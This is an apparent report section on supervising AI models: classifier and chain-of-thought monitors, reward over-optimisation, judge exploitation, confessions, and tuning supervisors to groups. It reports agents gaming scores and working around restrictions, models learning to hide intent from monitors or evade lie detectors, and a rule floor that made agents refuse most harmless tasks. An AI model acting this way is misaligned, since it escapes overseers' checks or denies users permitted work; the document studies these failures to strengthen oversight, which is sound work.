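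Recall can differ widely between these kinds of case. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, with its threshold set to flag 3 of 3,000 ordinary transcripts, caught between 0% and 85% of the known cases, depending on the kind. It caught only 7% of the real cases in which agents had gamed their scoring. An average across the kinds would have hidden this failure on the most realistic cases. The classifier's developers had not spent much effort on its instructions, so a better one is possible.

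Precision was also uncertain, because many flagged transcripts were ambiguous. Of the three flagged transcripts, two were misconduct and one was ambiguous. At a flag rate of about 1%, reviewers judged 25 transcripts and found 6 clear cases of misconduct, 5 clear false positives and 14 ambiguous cases. Precision was 24% if the ambiguous cases count as false positives and 80% if they count as misconduct. The classifier's scores were whole numbers from 1 to 100, and moving the threshold by one point could change the flag rate considerably.

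Developers can combine these measurements to estimate how much misconduct there is in total:

total cases = flagged transcripts × precision / recall

If reviewers confirm 40 of 100 flagged transcripts, the estimated total is about 47 cases if recall is 85% and about 570 if recall is 7%. This total depends most on recall, which is the weakest of the three measurements.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

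OpenAI made nearly the opposite choices when it began monitoring the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, its monitor covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. More serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

Anthropic's classifier has to decide before a command runs, so it must be quick, and an agent that got it to wrongly approve a single command could do immediate damage. OpenAI's monitor supports an investigation, in which the agent's stated reasons are useful evidence and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting anyone's work. However, the monitor's half-hour delay is too long for it to prevent a deletion.

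The monitor found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, especially when the user's request had inadvertently encouraged it. It had not found sabotage or scheming. If the strongest model is also the monitor, a scheming model might not report itself. OpenAI replied that the misbehaviour it saw came mostly from determination to complete the task, and that several monitors, including older models, check each session.

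OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, a recall of 100% on those reports, and also flagged behaviour they had not reported. But this is an easy test for a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, because employees report what they happen to notice, and they are least likely to notice an agent that is hiding something.

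## Using the supervisor's verdicts to train the larger model

When a supervisor only monitors the larger model, its misses don't affect what the model does next, but they do when its verdicts are used as rewards. An output that the supervisor approves by mistake gets the same reward as one it approves correctly, so the model learns to produce both. The supervisor's error rates before training are therefore a poor guide to its error rates afterwards.

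### How selection finds the supervisor's mistakes

The effect appears even without training, in best-of-n sampling, where a developer samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 79% of a model's outputs are ordinary and deserve 5 points out of 10, and 20% are excellent and deserve 9. The supervisor scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, but the supervisor treats a flaw in them as a strength and gives them 10.

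| Outputs sampled | Winner is excellent | Winner is a supervisor error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose a supervisor judges 99% of outputs correctly but gives its highest scores to the ones it misjudges. Using it to choose the best of ten outputs improves quality. But the chance that n outputs include at least one misjudged output is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so as n grows, the supervisor becomes more likely to choose a bad one. The score keeps rising after quality has collapsed, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning on these scores also makes the flaws the supervisor misses more common in everything the larger model writes.

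### The over-optimisation curve

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher score means lower true quality. Over-optimisation is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and treated the large reward model's scores as the true quality of the language model's outputs.

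They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For best-of-n sampling, true quality followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

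Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The size of the language model trained against them mattered surprisingly little. One with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise can't explain the fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, then half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising.

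Their setup treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so it left out the further error that can arise when human labels differ from what people actually want. This error matters more for intent, where annotators often can't establish the right label.

### Weak language models as judges

Language models used as judges have the same problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

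The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%. Adding a critic, as in debate, raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the decline. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the correct answers. On work that nobody can check, developers wouldn't know when to stop training. They could still see one warning sign, because the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

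When Kenton's team weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the model learned to exploit it faster. The wider gap in ability or the judge's lower accuracy might explain this. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training small Qwen models on school mathematics against judges of various sizes. If the gap determined the speed, a model should take longer to exploit a judge with a bigger advantage in ability over it. But in one planned comparison, the judge with the bigger advantage, which was also the less accurate one, was exploited 3.5 times sooner.

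Across Wang's 12 pairings, models exploited the more accurate judges less. During training, the share of the smallest model's answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it began. Twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap between judge and model, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, which is the arrangement scalable oversight needs.

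Developers can partly predict which of the judge's mistakes a model will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) bases the prediction on how often the model already produces a flawed kind of answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per training step, a flaw that appears in 1% of attempts and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of attempts and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so the model should exploit it first.

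This held in all 12 of the main runs in which a model exploited its judge. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. Models exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so a wrongly accepted answer stands out most where correct ones are rare. However, Lyu and colleagues had taught their model the flaws, which were otherwise too rare for it to exploit within 300 steps. In some runs a second flaw later displaced the first, so one audit before training isn't enough.

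The same reasoning applies to auto mode's classifier, which most often fails by treating a vague request as permission. Agents overreach fairly often in ordinary work, and the classifier accepts a good share of those cases. If Anthropic used the classifier's verdicts as rewards, an agent would probably learn this error first.

### Rewarding what the reasoning says

Using verdicts on the chain of thought as rewards can also teach a model to stop revealing its intent. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a weaker model reading a stronger one's reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They then added verdicts on the reasoning to the reward. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts, the stronger model kept cheating but stopped making its intent obvious in its reasoning, which removed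 the evidence the supervisor relied on.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that a model's reasoning may still contain an intent that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, because ordinary training rewards the final answer and puts only indirect pressure on the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a brief of the same title. It advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal, but accepts that rewarding good reasoning steps might one day be worth the loss of this evidence.

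The result doesn't rule out every reward applied to the reasoning. Baker's team hid the model's actions from the supervisor that provided the reward, and one commenter suggested that the model might have found it easier to work honestly if the supervisor had seen both its reasoning and its actions. A later study by Kaufmann and colleagues, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also discusses, found that monitoring becomes less effective when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. The two conflict when a model earns points for cheating but loses points for mentioning it. Rewarding the model for legible reasoning probably doesn't create this conflict.

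### Reward, detect or hold in reserve

Developers can use a supervisor's verdicts as rewards, or only to detect misconduct. They can also train the larger model on one supervisor's verdicts and keep a second supervisor out of training as a check.

One argument for using the supervisor's verdicts as rewards is that all alignment training relies on an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, such as human ratings. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* adds that leaving known misconduct in a model may be unsafe, but warns that training against the monitor may favour deception that is better hidden.

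Whether training on a supervisor's verdicts makes the larger model more honest or better at evading detection may depend on the supervisor's accuracy. FAR, an AI safety organisation, ran experiments that used lie detectors to help label training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught over about 80% of lies, or when training kept them close to an honest original model. By these results, many of the supervisors described so far are too inaccurate to train on, although the threshold may differ for other tasks.

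A supervisor outside training gives more trustworthy information about the finished model. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, makes the point with a simple calculation. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models but just 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models to pass, and passing is easy to fake, about 10% will still be aligned. If the developer instead leaves the test out of training and discards every model that fails, the share of aligned models among those that remain is

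(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

This is expensive. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer would need five or six full training runs on average to get one that passes. It also depends on a good test. If only 1% of methods produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned.

The reserve supervisor must also make different mistakes from the one used in training, because a second language model reading the same text may confirm the first one's errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that don't reason before scoring soon learned to exploit them. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the stronger judge that had supplied those judges' training labels, but they did so by learning to produce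 outputs that also deceived other judges, including those of a popular benchmark.

A better reserve supervisor would use different evidence from the one used in training. If rewards depend only on outputs and actions, developers can keep the chain of thought for checking, with a probe of the model's activations as a further backup. People should also review a random sample of the outputs that both supervisors approve, at least where people can judge them. Even a reserve supervisor becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting the training until it stops raising alarms are selecting for models that pass it.

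Detecting cheating can help improve a model without penalizing it directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests fixing the flaw in the task that made cheating possible, leaving the flagged attempt out of the training data, or working out which general principle the model broke and teaching that. Fixing the task is the safest option, since it removes the reward for cheating whether or not the supervisor notices the next attempt. Leaving out flagged attempts still favours unflagged ones, so training still selects for cheating that the supervisor misses.

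### Rewarding honest confessions

Another option is to reward a model for reporting its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is asked for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A judge then grades the confession for honesty and completeness. That grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

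In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the lengths right, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct. That is a share of all cases, so it isn't comparable with the false negative rates given earlier. If the model had misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations.

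In a second experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak, exploitable judge for both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse while the judge's scores for them improved, as in the over-optimisation experiments. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past the judge.

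That is plausible for a model that cuts corners, but less certain for one with a goal of its own and a reason to prepare a cover story. Most of the violations that confessions missed came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So confessions are better evidence of what a model knew than of whether its work is acceptable. They also don't prevent misconduct, and OpenAI describes the trial as small. If developers penalised answers because of what the model confessed, they would give it a reason to stop confessing.

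### Renewing the supervisor

A fixed supervisor becomes less reliable as training moves the larger model away from the outputs the supervisor learned to judge. Developers can pause training early, collect labels on the model's new outputs, and train a new supervisor before continuing. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount, up to some limit.

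In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was also reliable, whereas models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

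But repeatedly retraining the supervisor can undermine the one held in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who worries more about probes that developers retrain every hundred steps or so than about a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, developers can probably build a new one to check the result, but a probe that keeps adapting may push the model towards internal states that no probe can read.

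Wolf's experiment also had the advantage that the new labels in every round came from the same large reward model, which was correct by definition. Real developers will lose this advantage when models surpass their human raters, because the labels may then have to come from an earlier model. Kenton and colleagues consider using each generation of models to judge the next a natural course for AI development.

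An aligned model may be able to align a slightly more capable successor, which could then align the next, as in the chains of supervisors described earlier. A new model is weaker than its supervisor for much of its training, so the supervisor can shape the new model's aims while still able to judge them.

The main objection is that errors accumulate over generations of models. Suppose each generation inherits its supervisor's mistaken standards and adds new mistakes covering another 2% of cases. After ten generations, the standards are wrong in up to 20% of cases. If people find and correct half of all the mistakes in each generation, the total left after each correction never exceeds 2%. The outcome depends more on whether anyone outside the chain of models can still recognise its mistakes than on how good each supervisor is.

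A misaligned supervisor is a more serious problem than a mistaken one because it could reward its successor for sharing its goals through its verdicts alone.

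## Tuning supervisors to different groups and combining their verdicts

People who check a chain of models from outside will not always agree on what counts as a mistake. Suppose an employer asks a model to write a leaflet urging staff to vote against joining a union. Managers and union members would probably agree on what the leaflet is for, but not on whether a model should write it. A supervisor has to judge both, and its judgment on the second depends on whose standard it applies.

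A group-tuned supervisor is trained or instructed to judge as a particular group of people would. The group might be a country, a religious community, a profession or one company's staff. Even the verdict on the branch deletion described earlier depends partly on the group, since a two-person start-up may tolerate a clean-up of shared branches that a bank would forbid.

### Inferring the purpose once

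If groups mostly agree about an output's purpose, developers could build the supervisor to work in two steps. First, it would read the transcript once and record what the output is suited to achieve, whom it affects, whether the user authorised it and whether anyone can undo it. Then it would apply each group's standard to that record. Reading a long transcript takes most of the computation, so serving ten groups would take little more than serving one. Developers could also use the record to tell whether two groups disagree about the facts or only about the standard.

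In its simplest form, the second step would be

P(group accepts) = σ(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

Each a is the first step's rating of one attribute of the output, such as how easily someone could undo its effects. Each w is the weight the group gives that attribute, and b reflects how lenient the group is overall. As before, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This design still needs testing. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports the closest experiment, though it concerns preferences between responses rather than intent. It separates what an AI judge perceives in a response from how the judge ranks the things it perceives. It handles the ranking with a logistic model like the one above, with one set of weights for each source of judgements. Fine-tuning on all the data did better for three of the four judges, possibly because one set of weights can't express trade-offs that change with context.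 For example, a group may like bluntness in a code review and dislike it in a letter of condolence, but a single weight on bluntness can't be both positive and negative.

Purpose and standard can also be hard to separate. If the leaflet mentions that the site might close, managers may read that as information and union members as a threat. Most existing ratings don't help to separate the two, because someone who rates a reply as less toxic than others do may have noticed less hostility, or may have noticed just as much and minded it less.

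To test the design, developers could ask annotators from each group what each output is for and, as a separate question, whether it is acceptable. All groups would judge the same outputs. If people from different groups agree about an output's purpose about as often as people from the same group do, a shared first step loses little. The developers would then train a two-step supervisor, train a separate supervisor for each group, and compare both approaches with each group's verdicts on new outputs. They should look closely at outputs whose purpose the first step misidentified, because one such error can make the verdict wrong for every group.

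### Describing the group in the prompt

The easiest way to tune a supervisor is to add a sentence to its instructions asking it to judge as a member of a particular group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, each on a five-point scale. The paper compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings of the same texts from 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education.

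They compared whole distributions of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. Four men and four women gave one comment the same average rating, but the men's ratings clustered together while the women's ran from one end of the scale to the other. The score for a match between a judge and a group was

1 − EMD/4

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of probability that has to move to turn the judge's distribution into the group's, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. A perfect match scores 1.

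A supervisor with no group in its instructions is not neutral, because the judges matched White and college-educated raters best when the prompt named no group. For models trained to follow instructions, as most supervisors are, the average gap between how closely they matched White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the judge's probability one step further from Black raters' answers.

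Naming a group made little difference on average, but it moved instruction-trained judges closer to White raters and men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. Telling a judge to answer as a Black rater lowered its score for matching Black raters by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The table compares real differences between groups with the changes from naming a group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

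| Task and group | Group's real difference from the average rater | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

A description of a group can bring a supervisor's ratings closer to the group's without making the supervisor judge more like that group. The judges started by rating emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), so any description that raised their ratings tended to improve the match. Only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved the judges in the direction in which the group really differed. Developers can check for this by also trying the wrong description. If telling the supervisor to judge as an older man brings it just as close to young women's ratings, the improvement isn't specific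 to young women.

Larger models matched people better overall, but the descriptions helped them no more than they helped smaller models. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, moved closer to every group, but they started 0.077 further away.

Reward models barely respond to descriptions of the group they are meant to match. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, mostly with data from 2024, on questions from American opinion surveys. Yang tried a short biography (effect size 0.086), an instruction to answer as a member of the group (0.148), and a question and answer stating the person's attribute (0.064). All three effects were small, and most models matched the group better with no description.

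Without a description, these reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, whereas the judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' study best matched the college-educated. The studies used different models and questions, so developers can't use either one to predict whose judgements a new supervisor will reproduce and have to measure this themselves.

Describing someone's values can work much better than naming a demographic group, if the description includes only relevant details. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 artificial users from World Values Survey answers and style preferences, such as a preference for warm or concise replies. Six judges and reward models then had to pick the response each user would prefer, in 165,888 comparisons.

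The best model was right about 75% of the time when given a user's full profile of roughly 200 statements about values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from the relevant statements. The first figure still shows that models have trouble finding the relevant part of a long profile. A developer could add a separate search step to select a few statements before the supervisor judges anything.

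When values favoured one response and style the other, and the prompt didn't prioritise either, all six models followed style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. A supervisor with this tendency might approve a response because its wording suits a community's taste, even if the community would reject what it says.

### Writing the group's standard down

A group can also state its standard as rules. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor, the "superego", that checks an agent's plans before the agent acts. Users choose from a library of "constitutions", such as a vegan one, one for Jewish dietary law or a company's code of conduct. They set how strictly each one applies, from 1 for a gentle suggestion to 5 for an absolute rule. The superego can allow a plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user.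 Communities can publish their constitutions for others to copy and adapt.

Giving a supervisor written rules has an advantage over giving it only the name of a group, because members can read the rules and object to them. Written rules also suit supervisors that developers have trained to follow written policies. But a supervisor can use only a limited number of rules. When Watson and colleagues gave an agent 28 constitutions and had it plan a picnic, it drew on a few of them and justified its plan by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist. One precaution is to have the supervisor quote the rule behind each verdict, so that an ordinary program can check that the quote appears in the rules it was given.

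It remains unknown how well the superego enforces a particular group's standard. The benchmark tests used only the safety rules common to all users, and the planned tests of conflicts between personal and common rules have no published results.

### Training on a group's own ratings

Developers can instead train on judgements by members of the group. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

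The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new responses. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7 points, and models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models trained on men's. In all three comparisons, the models that scored better were trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly.

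These models wrote responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about supervisors. A supervisor trained on the harsher group's ratings would probably flag more responses. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of toxicity and emotional awareness, although these agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

Members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha within the groups, which is read like Cohen's kappa, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. A supervisor that returns one verdict for "women" or "conservatives" hides most of that disagreement.

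How developers handle disagreement can matter more than which group they choose. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

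Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so the last version left out most of the data, which may explain part of its poor result. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the raters. Still, the comparison supports keeping every rating when training a supervisor. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (0.242 compared with 0.198).

*DVMap* (2026) trains a model more directly to answer as a group does. The model receives a demographic profile and a question about values, reasons about how the profile bears on the question, then weighs the options and picks one. It earns a reward only if its choice matches the group's recorded answer. Developers could train a supervisor the same way by replacing the question about values with one about whether an output is acceptable. They would first need the group's verdicts on many outputs, and these are scarcest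 for small groups.

### One small model per community

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of this work, places several small models beside a large one. The small models are six copies of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. Each small model comments on a question. The large model can then summarise all the comments, choose the one that best fits a named group and answer accordingly, or answer once after reading each comment. In the last case, the system averages the answers, weighting them, for example, by the share of voters registered with each party.

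On an American opinion survey, the small models' help modestly increased how often ChatGPT predicted a group's most common answer, from 53.1% to 56.4%. The improvement was greatest for groups defined by political party, the subject the small models had learned about. The main advantage is that developers can add a small model for a neglected community without retraining the large one. For supervision, a small model could generate a comment on whether its community would accept an output, while the large model analyzes what the output does.

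Each of these small models provides a single view for a whole community. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step alternative that generates several views for each group and needs no community training data.

1. A model picks the characteristics that matter for a question, such as age, gender and religion, and looks up how common each is in the country.
2. It combines them into groups and multiplies the shares to estimate each group's size. If half the population are women and 20% of people have a degree, it estimates that 10% are women with degrees.
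3. It invents a typical member of each group and writes several different opinions that people in the group might hold.
4. It predicts an answer from each opinion, averages the answers within each group, and then combines the groups.

The multiplication in the second step is wrong wherever the characteristics are related, for instance if women are more likely than men to have degrees. A model also removes groups it rates as implausible, which may include real minorities. Even so, the predictions were closer to real survey answers than those of *Modular Pluralism*. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are the same, was 8.4% to 26.4% lower, depending on the model and the set of questions.

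Much of the benefit came from allowing for disagreement within groups. On survey questions where the researchers could check individual groups, using one opinion per group instead of several raised the distance from 0.267 to 0.381.

Wu and colleagues predicted survey opinions, not verdicts on AI outputs, and they warn against using the predictions to replace surveys or consultation. A supervisor's developers could still use such predictions more narrowly, to find outputs on which groups probably disagree and then recruit annotators from those groups.

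### Rules for combining verdicts

Developers need a rule for combining verdicts when one output reaches several groups, as a notice on a city's website might, or when they use the verdicts to train one model for everybody. If an output affects only the person who asked for it, as a meal plan usually does, the supervisor can apply just the standard that person has chosen.

Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and a supervisor tuned to each group estimates what share of that group would accept each of two versions of the notice.

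| Group | Share of population | Accept version X | Accept version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Smallest | 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Four common rules divide evenly over which version to publish.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by population | 0.79 | 0.69 | X |
| Majority, with each group backing the version it accepts more | 90% | 10% | X |
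| Mean with equal weight for each group | 0.60 | 0.67 | Y |
| Acceptance in the worst-off group | 0.1 | 0.6 | Y |

The weighted mean estimates how many people would accept each version. It works only if the groups cover the population without overlapping. A developer who averages verdicts for "women" and "Black people", for example, counts Black women twice. The majority rule does not measure how strongly a group rejects an output, so X would still win even if nobody in the smallest group accepted it.

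Equal weighting gives small groups more influence, but the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. If the developer splits the largest group into three with identical views, the equal-weight mean becomes 0.72 for X and 0.68 for Y, and X wins. *Demographic Pluralism* found that equal weighting predicted survey results slightly more accurately than population weighting, partly because the method made larger errors for larger groups. Wu and colleagues say that this does not make equal weighting a universal rule of fairness.

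Choosing the version with the highest minimum acceptance across groups protects the smallest group here. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that Ali and colleagues cite, applies the same principle to training on human preferences. But the rule lets very small groups decide the outcome. A fourth group with 1% of the population could switch the choice back to X if it accepted X at 0.3 and Y at 0.05.

The worst-off rule also tends to depend on the least certain estimate, because small groups usually supply few raters. Suppose ten people from the smallest group rate the notice, and one accepts X while six accept Y. By the Wilson formula given earlier, the true share could be between 2% and 40% for X and between 31% and 83% for Y. These ranges overlap, so the developer should collect more ratings before relying on the rule.

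A combined figure can also be right when the figure for every group is wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates. The model's average of 50% is still correct. Developers should therefore measure a supervisor's errors for each group before combining any results.

Similar choices arise when the supervisors can only allow or block. Suppose five group-tuned supervisors each wrongly vote to block 2% of the outputs their group would accept. If one vote is enough to block an output and the supervisors' errors are independent, the system will block 9.6% of the outputs that all five groups would accept (1 − 0.98⁵). Requiring all five to vote to block almost eliminates those false blocks, but it lets through any output that even one supervisor allows.

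### Juries

Jury learning, which Gordon and others introduced in 2022 and Ali and colleagues cite, trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge an output, rather than how a group would judge it on average. The developer decides who sits on the jury, and the model predicts their votes. This can recover minority views that a majority vote over all annotators loses. It also fits evidence, cited by Occhipinti and colleagues, that people's past judgements predict their next ones better than demographic labels do.

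The main decision is then how to divide the jury's seats. A jury of ten with six, three and one members from the groups above would give X about 7.9 votes on average and Y about 6.9. If the notice mainly concerns the smallest group, the city might give that group five seats, the largest three and the middle two. X would then average 4.8 votes and Y 6.5. Only the seat allocation differs between the two juries, so the city would have to justify it. The allocation is at least visible, whereas in a model trained on everyone's ratings, people's influence depends on how many ratings they happened to supply.

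### A shared floor

A shared floor is a set of rules that every output must satisfy before any group's standard applies. It prevents groups from approving certain harms and saves each group from writing its own rule against harms such as fraud. The superego has such a floor, and Watson and colleagues tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks for agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from 53% to 99%.

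Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from about 5% to about 75%. With Claude Sonnet 4, they rose from 2.3% to 52.3%. The researchers then clarified the floor's wording, for example by telling the superego to assume that people may use accounts they have access to. With Claude, refusals of harmless tasks fell to 2.3%, while the system still refused 96.6% of harmful ones. The researchers revised the wording after studying mistakes on these same tasks, so performance on new tasks may be worse. Because a floor applies to everybody, its false alarms can affect everybody, which is a good reason to keep the floor short and test it with every group.

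Developers can also set a minimum level of acceptance, such as half of every group, and choose the output with the highest weighted mean among those that meet it. In the example, Y is the choice under this rule. If no output qualifies, the supervisor can trigger a new draft or send the decision to a person.

### Stereotypes and divided groups

One objection to group tuning is that it replaces people with caricatures. The evidence supports this when developers only name the group. Yang also tested whether reward models preferred stereotyped sentences more often when told which group to represent. Two of the five models did, in 73% and 92% of the statistical tests, while one preferred them less often in 72% of the tests.

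The objection is weaker against supervisors trained on a group's own judgements, because those judgements can show where the group doesn't differ from others. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing on questions where groups hardly differ, since tuning should leave those answers nearly unchanged. A supervisor fails this test if it finds more emails offensive once it is tuned to judge as a woman would, even though women's ratings are the same as everyone else's.

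Disagreement within groups is harder to handle. With an alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, two members of the same group may differ about as much as members of different groups do. Instead of a single verdict, a supervisor can report the expected split, such as "about 60% of this group would accept it". Developers can also check whether knowing someone's group improves predictions of that person's verdicts. If it doesn't, they have no reason to tune by group for that kind of output.

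Tuning supervisors to individuals avoids the problem only where an output affects one person. When it affects many, someone still has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts of their supervisors. Individual tuning also requires the supervisor to hold a detailed profile of each user, and Ghate and colleagues say this calls for the user's explicit permission and the right to inspect and delete the profile.

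### Who decides

The examples above show that whoever defines the groups can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Developers tend to use the categories that surveys already record, such as age, gender and race, although a person's profession or religion may matter more when judging a particular output. Finer categories soon leave too few raters in each group, which is why Occhipinti and colleagues stopped at combinations of two characteristics.

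Letting communities write their own constitutions takes some of this power away from developers. It also gives power to whoever writes for the community, and a religious community's constitution might reflect the views of its leaders more than those of its members. Publishing who wrote a constitution and how members voted on it would help outsiders judge how well it represents the group. Members also need a way to choose a different standard without leaving the community.

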